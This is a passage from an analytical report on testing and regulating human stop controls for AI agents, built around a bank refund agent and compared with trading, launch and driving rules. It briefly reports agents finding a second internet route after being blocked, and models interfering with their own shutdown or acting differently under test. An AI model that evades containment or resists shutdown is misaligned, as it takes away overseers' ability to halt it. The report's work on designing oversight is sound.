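In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes a broader objection to relying on people. He surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. He says the policies still legitimise flawed algorithms, because everyone can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

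The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the board refuses to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised, then agrees when it hears that an employee can stop the agent at any time. If the employee can't act fast enough, customers are worse off than they would have been with no override, because the board would not have approved the agent without one.

The main reply to Green is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and that better design, training and limits on workload make it effective. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Anthropic was responding to Green, but both recommend measures of this kind. Zhang and colleagues want drivers to be trained in taking over and to have no handheld devices when they might need to do so urgently. Anthropic wants developers to give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and a simple way to intervene. It opposes rules that would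 make people approve every action, because it expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents that these rules would restrict, so it has an interest in opposing them.

The driver studies support the reply on speed. An audible warning, free hands and one earlier take-over each saved a second or more. But those drivers were responding to an obvious hazard. The responders at OpenAI on 27 June had a warning and presumably knew their jobs, but still misjudged what they saw. Nothing in the driver research suggests practice would help with that kind of judgement. On workload, Anthropic's figures fit the idea that people supervise less as the number of steps grows, but they don't show that a limit would make people better at spotting errors.

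Green's claim that people can't do the oversight expected of them is strongest for routine approval. Users who auto-approve no longer review actions beforehand, and Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. The claim is weaker for interruption, because most of the policies Green examined instead have a person review an algorithm's decision or advice. People do interrupt agents, and more often as they gain experience, but it isn't known whether they interrupt when it matters.

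His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Yue's case fits it, since she let the agent work on her real inbox with an instruction to ask first. But the instruction was only part of her reason for doing so, and she is only one user.

On balance, Green is right that a company should get no credit for an override merely because a person is in charge of it. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, support any proposed human oversight with evidence, and then obtain public approval. Public approval makes little sense for a bank's refund agent, but the other two requirements apply well. The bank's board could ask whether it would still accept the agent if nobody pressed the stop for an hour. If not, the bank should change the agent before training the employee.

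### Four remedies and their costs

The bank can make that change in several ways, most of which reduce how much depends on a fast human reaction.

| Remedy | How it helps the person | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for rare, high-impact actions | The agent waits, so she needn't notice anything herself | Delay, and someone to answer requests | Many small harmful actions |
| Rate limit | She has longer to respond | Slower work every day, even when nothing is wrong | A single severe action |
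| Automatic trip with human restart | Software stops the agent, and she decides only about the restart | False stops, and time spent on restarts | Faults that don't meet the trip's conditions |
| Staffed monitoring | She is awake, at the console and expecting alerts | Wages around the clock | Anything that finishes before she can act |

Approval is practical only if it is rare. At 1,080 refunds an hour and 20 seconds for each review, the bank would need six people doing nothing else, and 20 seconds is hardly enough to read the customer's file. If the bank requires approval only for refunds above £500, and one in a hundred is that large, there are about 11 requests an hour. One employee could spend two minutes on each and have more than half her time free.

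Anthropic's data suggest that many agents could work this way, since only 0.8 per cent of the actions it examined appeared irreversible. Claude estimated that share, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. The share would be much higher for a refund agent, because money is difficult to recover once it reaches a customer. The bank therefore has to set a threshold based on the amount at stake. The agent also needs a rate limit, because it could still send a thousand wrong refunds of £20 without requesting approval.

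Of the controls, the rate limit slows normal operation the most. A backlog that the agent could clear in an hour at full speed takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 0.3 refunds a second. The bank might accept that delay for refunds, because customers are used to waiting a day or two. It couldn't accept a similar delay from its network agent, which has to block a hijacked account before the thief empties it.

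An automatic trip removes the 90 seconds the employee needs to decide. With the slower rate and the queue cancelled, wrong refunds fall from 48 to 21. The trip could respond to a customer who receives two refunds for one order, or to an hourly total far above normal. It isn't a human override, so the bank still needs a manual stop for everything the conditions miss. Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, relies on automatic checks instead of constant approval requests. Willison considers it better than those requests, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases.

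People are better suited to approving restarts than to making emergency stops because they have time to investigate before a restart. But they also face pressure from waiting customers and from managers who want the agent running again. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after opening the security incident, once it had blocked the route to the internet that it knew about. By 8 July, the agents had found another route. The person who approves a restart should therefore be free to leave the agent off until they know the cause.

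Staffed monitoring costs the most in wages. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. They may see a serious fault only once a year, and a person who has never stopped the agent will probably be slower the first time, as drivers were. Regular drills would help, though they would take some working time.

For the refund agent, the rate limit and the automatic trip should come first, since both work even when nobody is paying attention. Requiring approval for large refunds costs little more. The bank could then manage with an on-call employee who can stop the agent from her phone, and save the staffed desk for the network agent, where seconds matter and false stops are dangerous. A smaller company that can't find anyone to answer alerts at night could run its agent only during office hours and leave refunds until morning.

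## Testing the stop and stating how sure the result is

The on-call employee with the stop on her phone can protect the bank only if the stop works when she uses it. One successful test is weak evidence that it will, because a stop that fails one time in twenty will pass a single test 95 per cent of the time. To learn more, the bank has to stop the agent many times, in conditions like those it expects, and count the failures.

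### The test procedure

The bank can run the tests on a copy of its system, with invented customers and a test version of the payment service, so that no real money moves.

1. Choose the scenarios. For the refund agent these should include an ordinary afternoon, a full queue, several sub-agents at work, a locked account, and a model that doesn't respond. At least one should interrupt a refund between its payment and its entry in the ledger.

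2. Set the pass criterion before the first run. The last column of the bank's requirement already lists what counts as a failure, such as a refund request that leaves more than ten seconds after the command. The bank also has to decide what makes a run invalid, for example a power cut in the test room. Otherwise testers may be tempted to write off an awkward failure as a problem with the set-up.

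3. Run the agent under realistic load, with as many refunds, tools and sub-agents as on a busy day. An idle agent is easy to stop.

4. Have the real operator stop it without warning. The test lead introduces a fault, such as refunds to the wrong customers, and the employee on duty gets the alert on her usual phone. She knows that the bank holds drills but not when. The alert and the console must look as they do in live operation, or she will recognise the drill.

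5. Record the times and the end state. The tester notes when the fault began, when the alert arrived, when the employee gave the command, and when each layer of the system last acted. These give the detection, decision and propagation times. The tester then compares the bank's ledger with the payment service's records and accounts for every refund.

6. Look for anything that survived. The tester compares the processes running on each machine before and after the stop, and looks for queued jobs and open approval requests. She also presents the agent's old access tokens to the payment service, which should refuse them. This is quicker than watching for an hour to see whether anything uses them.

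7. Restart the agent. The tester first sends a start command and triggers the scheduler, and neither should have any effect. Then the payments manager restarts the agent, and the tester checks that no customer receives a second refund.

The time limit needs a margin for measurement error. If the clocks on the bank's console and at the payment service can differ by a second, a measured 9.5 seconds might really be 10.5, so the tester should pass only runs that measure nine seconds or less.

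Who tests the stop also matters, because the people who built it tend to test for the faults they have already thought of. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which licenses commercial rocket launches, requires a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software. The bank could adopt the same rule at little expense.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the stop works with probability R each time, and one run doesn't affect the next. The chance that it works in all of n runs is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If the true reliability were 95 per cent, for example, the chance of 59 clean runs in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. A tester who sees 59 clean runs can therefore claim a reliability of at least 95 per cent, because a worse stop would have produced that result less than one time in twenty. The general rule for a claim at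 95 per cent confidence, when no run fails, is:

**Rⁿ ≤ 0.05**

The "95 per cent confidence" describes the test method. If a stop falls short of the claim, a tester who follows this rule will approve it at most 5 per cent of the time. The figure doesn't mean that the stop has a 95 per cent chance of working.

The bank can decide which claim it needs by estimating how often it will use the stop. Engineers call each use of a protective system, in a test or in operation, a demand. The three false alarms a month in the earlier example make 36 demands a year. The table assumes that the stop is exactly as reliable as claimed.

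| Reliability claimed | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails | Expected failures in 36 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 0.36 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 0.036 |

The documentation for `reliability`, a Python package for calculations like this, also gives 2,995 for the last row and warns that a single failure during the test invalidates the claim.

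Thirty runs without a failure support a reliability of only about 90.5 per cent. A stop that fails one time in twenty would still pass all 30 runs about 21 per cent of the time.

The third column applies only if the bank decided before the test to allow one failure. A bank that planned 59 runs and saw one fail can claim about 92 per cent. It shouldn't keep testing until it gets 59 consecutive clean runs, because even a poor stop will eventually produce such a streak. It is generally better to find the cause, repair it and restart the count from zero, since the repaired stop is a different system.

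The same sum works for time limits. If the tester counts every stop that takes longer than ten seconds as a failure, 59 clean runs support the claim that at least 95 per cent of stops finish within ten seconds. The bank can also use the sum to work out what limit it could promise. If the slowest of 59 stops took 8.4 seconds, the bank can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of stops take 8.4 seconds or less.

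These numbers of runs are practical for testing the mechanism, because a script can send the stop command through the same channel as the console. At 15 minutes a run, 299 runs take about 75 hours. Doing 2,995 runs takes about a month, or just over three days on ten separate copies of the system.

It is much harder to run enough tests on the person than on the script. A surprise drill every month for a year gives 12 runs, and even if she stops the agent in time in all of them, they support a claim of only about 78 per cent reliability. An override that needs both the person and the mechanism can't be more reliable than the less reliable of the two. The bank should therefore report the two results separately, since 299 clean runs by a script don't show that anybody would have pressed the button.

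### Why rocket makers can claim 99.9 per cent

If a rocket leaves its planned path, a flight termination system ends the flight, for example by shutting down the engines or setting off an explosive charge. On many rockets, the system is a human override because a range safety officer on the ground gives the command. Others carry an autonomous system that ends the flight without a human command.

Where a failed launch could do the most harm, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires these systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. The figure applies separately to the equipment on the vehicle and to any equipment elsewhere, so if both only just meet it, the chance that both work is about 99.8 per cent. The requirement is in Part 450, the set of rules that has covered all US launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

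Less dangerous flights can use a less reliable system. The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) accepts a reliability of 0.900 at 95 per cent confidence where a foreseeable failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control. Above that range, the 0.999 rule applies. A bank could also match its claim to the possible harm. It might accept 95 per cent for an agent that issues small refunds slowly, and require 99 per cent for one that can move large sums.

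To meet the 0.999 rule, launch companies submit a description and diagrams of the termination system, the analyses behind its reliability figure, and their test plans. They must use a method of showing compliance that the FAA accepts, but they don't have to trigger the system 2,995 times. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required them to demonstrate the predicted reliability by analysis, with a statistically valid model of the system.

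The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the detailed requirements for US test ranges. The council considers the 0.999 requirement met if a system complies with the standard, which combines design rules, component tests, and tests of the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a prediction based on the design and supported by tests, rather than a success rate measured over a thousand terminations. A supplier who offers "99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence" for an agent's stop could mean a predicted rate or a measured one, so the buyer should ask which.

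Some of the component tests are statistical, such as the one for percussion primers, which are small charges that fire when struck. Testers fire a series of primers to find the weakest blow that sets one off with a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. They then fire another 105 at three temperatures, some with that blow and some with twice the force expected in use. They need far fewer than 2,995 primers because a harder blow makes a primer more likely to fire, so results for weak blows also support predictions about strong ones.

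An agent's stop has no such well-understood curve. A successful stop with 100 queued refunds doesn't show how the stop would behave with 10,000, because the software may hit a limit somewhere in between. The bank can still test with a margin, using a longer queue and more sub-agents than it ever expects, but it can't convert that margin into a percentage.

Unlike a rocket maker, the bank can stop a copy of its whole system thousands of times without destroying anything, so it should rely more on such trials and less on analysis.

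### What component tests add

Trials of the whole system can easily miss a fault that appears only if the stop comes at a precise moment. Suppose a refund takes four seconds, and for a tenth of a second the payment has gone out but the agent hasn't recorded it. A stop at a random moment during the refund has a 2.5 per cent chance of landing in that gap, so there is about a 22 per cent chance that 59 such stops would all miss it. A component test can hold the agent in that gap and then stop it, as many times as the tester likes.

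Component tests can also create faults that rarely occur on their own. The Range Commanders Council requires fail-safe circuits to accept injected failures so that testers can check how the circuits respond. It also requires developers to plan for corrupted memory, a slow clock, and an overwhelming flood of random data. A tester at the bank could make the payment service respond late or twice, or cut the connection just as the stop command goes out.

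The whole stop can fail even when every component tests well. The bank's system has seven layers, from the model session to the outside payment service. If a complete stop needs all seven to respond, and each does so 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, the whole stop works only about 93 per cent of the time. The stop can also fail when every component works correctly but in the wrong order. If the queue clears before the sub-agents end, for example, a sub-agent has time to add another refund to it. Only a test with every part running is likely to find that kind of fault.

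### What the numbers assume

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is hard to achieve with software. Primers from the same factory differ slightly, so firing two provides more information than firing one, but copies of a program are identical, and 59 runs with the same refunds, queue and timing may provide no more information than a single run. The tester should vary the customers, the amounts, the load and the moment of the stop. Copies that run side by side should not share a test payment service, since one fault there could affect all of them.

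The system must also stay the same throughout. If the supplier updates the model after run 40, the bank has 40 runs on one system and 19 on another. For each run, the tester should record the agent's permissions and the versions of the model, the orchestrating program and the tools.

Finally, the test conditions have to represent those in which the bank will use the stop. If it spreads 60 runs evenly over six scenarios and all are clean, it can claim 95 per cent for that mixture. The ten runs with a full queue support only about 74 per cent for that scenario. Real emergencies are unlikely to follow the same mixture. A fault that makes the agent issue too many refunds may also fill the queue, so the bank may need the stop most often in a scenario it tested only ten times. It should complete the full number of runs in the worst scenario it considers plausible.

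A test result should therefore include the conditions of the test. The bank could report: "In 299 runs between 2 and 9 November, with a full queue and four sub-agents, no refund request left more than ten seconds after the command. This supports a reliability of at least 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for these versions and conditions." The report should also list the invalid runs and why each was excluded.

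### When to test again

The Range Commanders Council requires makers of flight termination systems to get approval before modifying an approved system, even if they only substitute a component or use a new test procedure. They may also have to repeat the qualification tests. A second manufacturer of the same part has to pass the same tests as the first. For most components, the original manufacturer has to pass them again if it moves production or interrupts it for more than three years. If a flight is harsher than predicted, the components have to qualify again for the harsher conditions.

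A new version of a model replaces the old one and does the same job, but it may differ in ways that affect a stop. The table lists suggested tests for the bank to repeat after the most likely changes.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The agent may work faster, use tools differently or create more sub-agents | Whole-system runs in the worst scenario |
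| New tool | The agent has another way to act, which the stop may not close | Component tests of the tool, then whole-system runs |
| Wider permissions | Old credentials may open more systems, and more work may be half-finished | Checks for surviving credentials, and runs that use the new access |
| New version of the orchestrating program | Cancellation may work differently | Component tests and whole-system runs |
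| Higher rate limit | More refunds go out before the halt | Runs at the new rate, and the count of actions before a halt |
| New console or new staff | People may take longer to respond | Surprise drills |

Narrower permissions usually need less testing, but the bank should check that the separate clean-up program can still cancel pending refunds.

Suppliers sometimes change a hosted model without the customer noticing. The contract should require notice of each change and, if possible, let the bank stay on a named version until it has tested the new one. The bank can also run a few test stops every week. Five clean runs support a reliability of only about 55 per cent, so they can't replace the full test, but they will quickly reveal a stop that has broken completely. The Range Commanders Council similarly requires equipment that flies more than once to pass an acceptance test and an end-to-end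 test between flights.

Even with an unchanged model, the agent may behave differently in an emergency than it did in the tests. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown or behaved differently under test, so successful runs with a cooperative agent are poor evidence that the stop would work on an uncooperative one. In at least one scenario, the bank should replace the agent with a simple program that has the same access, ignores every request to stop and keeps submitting refund requests. If refunds still end within ten seconds, the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and that result should largely hold if the model changes. If they continue, the bank should redesign the stop before it counts any more runs.

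## How regulators check human-operated stops in trading and driving

So far the bank has written and tested its own stop requirement. In share trading and automated driving, an outside authority already checks whether people can stop or override fast software. Trading firms test their own controls and report on them every year, and supervisors read some of the reports. Carmakers must satisfy an approval authority before they sell the car.

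### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router's servers still held a piece of code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician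 failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders went through the eighth server, which kept sending out smaller orders for each one because it never counted the original as complete. It made over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

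From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

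The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. The old code then started up on those servers too.

### Whether a kill button would have helped

The SEC found that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, had no limit on the firm's total exposure that would block further orders, and had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. It also found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

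Comparing the orders would have helped most, because it didn't need a person. Another part of Knight's system had already detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

A kill button would have made the stop itself faster, but staff seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes finding the cause. If somebody had disconnected the router after five minutes, and the loss had grown steadily, Knight would have lost about $51 million. The true figure could be quite different, since the loss depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. To disconnect the router that early, staff would have needed an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

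A button that only cancelled open orders would not have stopped Knight's router from sending new ones, and no button could have reversed the completed trades. Knight needed an automatic limit for the first seconds, a way to disconnect the router, and permission for staff to disconnect it as soon as they suspected a fault.

### A review that missed the router

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. Subsection (c) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Subsection (e) requires them to review those controls at least once a year and requires the chief executive to certify that the controls comply with the rule.

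In its account of the rule, the SEC doesn't mention a specific duty to have a kill button. It treated the lack of guidance on disconnecting as a breach of subsection (b), the general duty to manage the risks of market access. A broker with a working button could therefore still break the rule if it had no guidance on when to press it.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC counted this as a violation even though it was a drafting error.

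Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

An assessor of the bank's refund agent could make the same mistake by checking only that each control on the bank's list works. The list doesn't show which controls are missing, so she should also start from a harm, such as paying a customer twice, and ask which control would prevent it.

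After the loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, capital limits and incident response.

### The EU's kill functionality

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, explicitly requires a stop, which it calls "kill functionality". Since January 2018, it has applied to investment firms that use trading algorithms. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues to which it is connected.

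The table compares the regulation with the seven questions that the bank had to answer about its own stop.

| Question | Answer in RTS 6 | Article |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stop? | Unexecuted orders, with separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or system | 12, 14 |
| Who may stop it? | The firm decides, but compliance staff need direct access to the kill functionality or constant contact with someone who has it | 2 |
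| What does that person do? | The firm writes its own policy on using the kill functionality | 14 |
| How quickly must it stop? | "Immediately", with no figure | 12 |
| What safe state must it leave? | A shutdown must not create disorderly trading, and the firm needs another way to manage its open orders and positions | 14 |
| Who may restart it? | After an automatic shutdown for too many repeated executions, a designated member of staff | 15 |
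| What must the stop not depend on? | Normal load, since the controls have to withstand twice the recent peak | 10 |

The kill functionality cancels orders but doesn't halt the algorithm that sends them, so a firm with a fault like Knight's would also need the shutdown arrangements in Article 14. The bank's stop likewise has to cover both the refund queue and the agent.

Under Article 12, a firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could cancel all its orders but couldn't single out those from one faulty algorithm. AI agents need their own accounts for the same reason.

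Under Article 15 of the European Commission's rules, a trading system must also disable itself automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person re-enables it. This combination of automatic stop and human restart would suit the refund agent. Article 16 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch the trading in real time, and the firm must periodically test that the right people can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

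The five-second limit applies only to detection. The regulation sets no specific time limit for the decision, which staff must make "in a timely manner", or for a cancellation to reach the trading venues. A supervisor could measure whether an alert came within five seconds, but would have to argue about whether a stop was immediate.

### How supervisors check the self-assessments

Under Article 9, each firm must assess itself once a year and issue a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies it found.

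The assessment includes a stress test of the trading systems and of the controls in Articles 12 to 18, which include the kill functionality. The firm runs one test with twice the highest number of messages from the past six months, and another with twice the highest trading volume. The tests must not affect live trading.

This is more than most companies do for their agents, but the European Commission doesn't specify how many times the firm should operate the stop or how reliable it has to be. A firm that operated the stop once in each test, with no failures, could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it works at least about 22 per cent of the time. Passing the annual test mainly rules out a stop that has broken completely or can't cope with heavy load.

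The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has a self-assessment form with a separate entry for each article, including the one on kill functionality. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, also expects firms to state whether they comply with each relevant article and explain why. A firm that does this can't easily skip the kill functionality, but the firm itself judges whether it complies.

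The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks whether firms follow them. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA read the latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents of ten trading firms, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, and that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some self-assessments left out parts of the rules, such as those on outsourcing. Some firms had out-of-date policies or hadn't recorded who was allowed to operate each algorithm. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulation tests. Some firms had hired external auditors to review their self-assessments, which the FCA regarded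 as good practice.

The FCA doesn't mention the kill functionality in its published findings, and it doesn't report operating any firm's controls itself. Its review is good evidence of how well firms document their controls and weaker evidence of whether the stops work. The FCA asked for an attestation from two firms that had to improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

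### What supervisors expect when trading systems use AI

In February 2026, ESMA published non-binding guidance for national supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which firms can also use to check their own compliance. The briefing followed a 2024 joint exercise in which EU supervisors found that most firms had controls on outgoing orders, but that their practices varied and were not always robust.

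Several of ESMA's points would be useful in any contract for an AI agent:

- Firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic or retraining a machine-learning component. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change without anyone having tested the result.
- A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend or end its trading unconditionally, without needing the supplier's consent or help.
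- When an algorithm splits a large order, the firm should check the running total against the original order, to prevent loops. This is the check that Knight's router lacked.
- Traders should not be able to override the firm's hard limits on their own, for example by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

ESMA also says the rules on algorithmic trading apply even if a person authorises every order, as long as a computer determined the order's price, timing or size. The bank's stop requirement should likewise apply even if an employee approves each large refund.

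Some firms now use generative AI and other advanced models to produce signals that a conventional trading algorithm acts on, often with no human involvement. ESMA expects these firms to account for the risks of those signals when they set limits on orders. This is a sensible place for the control, because a limit on the number or value of orders works even if nobody can explain the signals that led to them. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be much harder than limiting orders.

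*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory AFM study from April, takes the position that trading systems should always remain controllable and that firms are fully accountable for self-learning models. The AFM also wants supervisors to set clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale. It warns that several well-run models can disrupt a market by reacting to each other. A firm's own stop can't solve this problem, because each firm might see nothing wrong with its own model and have no reason to stop it. The AFM therefore asks whether additional powers to act are needed in such cases, but leaves the question open.

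In the meantime, the Dutch regulator AFM is applying the existing rules. It is telling firms to show where they use AI in their trading systems, retest algorithms after material changes, and report incidents, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*.

### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and similar roads. Trading rules assume that somebody at the firm is watching, but this regulation lets the driver turn her attention to something else, as long as she is available to take over.

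The driver can override the system by steering or braking. Her steering has to exceed a threshold, so that she doesn't take control by accidentally knocking the wheel. The car can also prompt her to take over, for example when it approaches the end of the motorway. If she doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops by itself, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

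Ten seconds is far longer than the average take-over time in the driver studies, though some drivers were slower. The car stops even if the driver is asleep, so the arrangement doesn't depend on every driver taking over in time.

The bank could copy this default by having the refund agent stop and leave its work in the safe state if nobody answers an alert about it within a set time. Unlike the car, though, the agent should pause while it waits for an answer. The car is supposed to keep driving safely during those ten seconds, but a refund agent that has triggered an alert may be paying the wrong customers.

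A national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it with such a system. The authority, or a technical service working for it, tests the car on a track and in real traffic. It also audits the maker's safety management, meaning its processes for identifying and dealing with hazards during design, production and use. The audit is necessary because track tests cannot cover every situation on the road.

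A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. The maker needs an approved process for managing updates and must work out whether each one affects a feature the authority has approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority.

Fully automated vehicles, for which the UN has been developing further rules, may have nobody on board who can drive. With no driver to respond to a takeover request, the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself. Assessors then can't count a driver's override as a safeguard, so they have to rely more on the maker's safety management, tests, and reports from vehicles in use.

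### How the two regimes compare

| | Algorithmic trading under RTS 6 | Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | One firm's trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality | A type of vehicle, including the driver's override and the takeover request |
| Tester | The firm itself | The approval authority or its technical service, as well as the maker |
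| Timing | Before deployment, every year, and after substantial changes | Before approval, and again if a change affects the approval |
| After a software update | The firm reviews the change and retests if it is material | The maker assesses the update and returns to the authority if it affects an approved feature |
| Main weakness | The firm judges its own stop | The authority sees a sample of situations before sale |

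The car regime provides stronger evidence about the stop because someone other than the maker operates the stop. This works because the maker sells many copies of the same car, so the authority's tests apply to all of them. A supplier also sells the same agent to many customers, but each customer connects it to different tools and accounts. An authority could test whether the agent's own process halts on command, but not whether a bank's payment tool also stops, because that tool isn't part of the product.

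In this respect agents are more like trading systems, which each firm puts together for itself. An annual self-assessment is a realistic starting point for agents, and a company can adopt one without waiting for a regulator. The bank could improve on the trading version by having an outsider choose the scenarios and watch the employee stop the agent. An annual check is also not enough for an agent whose model or tools change more often, so ESMA's list of changes that call for retesting is a better guide than a fixed schedule. RTS 6 also requires trading firms to reconcile their own logs with the records of trading venues and brokers. That requirement needs no improvement, and the bank would do the same with its payment service's records.

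The harder difference is in what the software can do. Cars and trading algorithms have few enough actions that a regulator can define what stopping means for all of them. A car can steer, brake and accelerate, and stopping is usually the safest thing it can do in an emergency. A trading algorithm submits, changes and cancels orders, so a firm can block or count everything it does at the point where orders leave for the market.

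The refund agent is close to this because nearly all the harm it can do passes through one payment tool, so the bank can apply most of the trading rules to it. An office agent that can send email, edit files, run code and buy things can do harm through several tools. Its owner would have to route every tool through one gateway before a limit or a stop could cover them all, and would then need a different safe state for each kind of action. If the agent can write and run its own code, it may also bypass the gateway, so the owner has to block all other connections as well.

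## The stop-button rule in the EU AI Act

The rules on trading and lane keeping each cover one kind of system, but the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in many sectors. Its Article 14 mentions a "stop" button, but applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably leaves out the bank's refund agent. For most of the systems it does cover, no outsider has to check that the stop button works, and the European standard that should supply the technical detail is still a draft.

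### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between a provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, who uses the system in its own organisation. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that the provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

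Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
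- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (d) and (e) are easy to confuse. A recruiter who moves a rejected candidate back onto the shortlist is overriding an output under point (d). If she stops the agent halfway through a batch of applications, she is interrupting the system under point (e).

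Point (e) loosely covers three of the seven questions that the bank had to answer about its own stop. The people assigned to oversight may stop the system, they use a button or something similar, and the system must end in a safe state, which the article doesn't define. The article sets no time limit, doesn't list the parts that must halt and has no rule on restarting. Paragraph 4 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a system that merely gives advice doesn't need a stop.

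According to Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it can't override and that it responds to the human operator (as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). This supports the bank's rule that a stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and creates no duty of its own.

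Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend use of the system if it presents a risk. An employer therefore can't meet its obligations just by buying an agent with a good stop button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. This is close to Green's objection, but the EDPS thinks oversight can be improved and proposes measures to do so.

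### Which agents are high-risk

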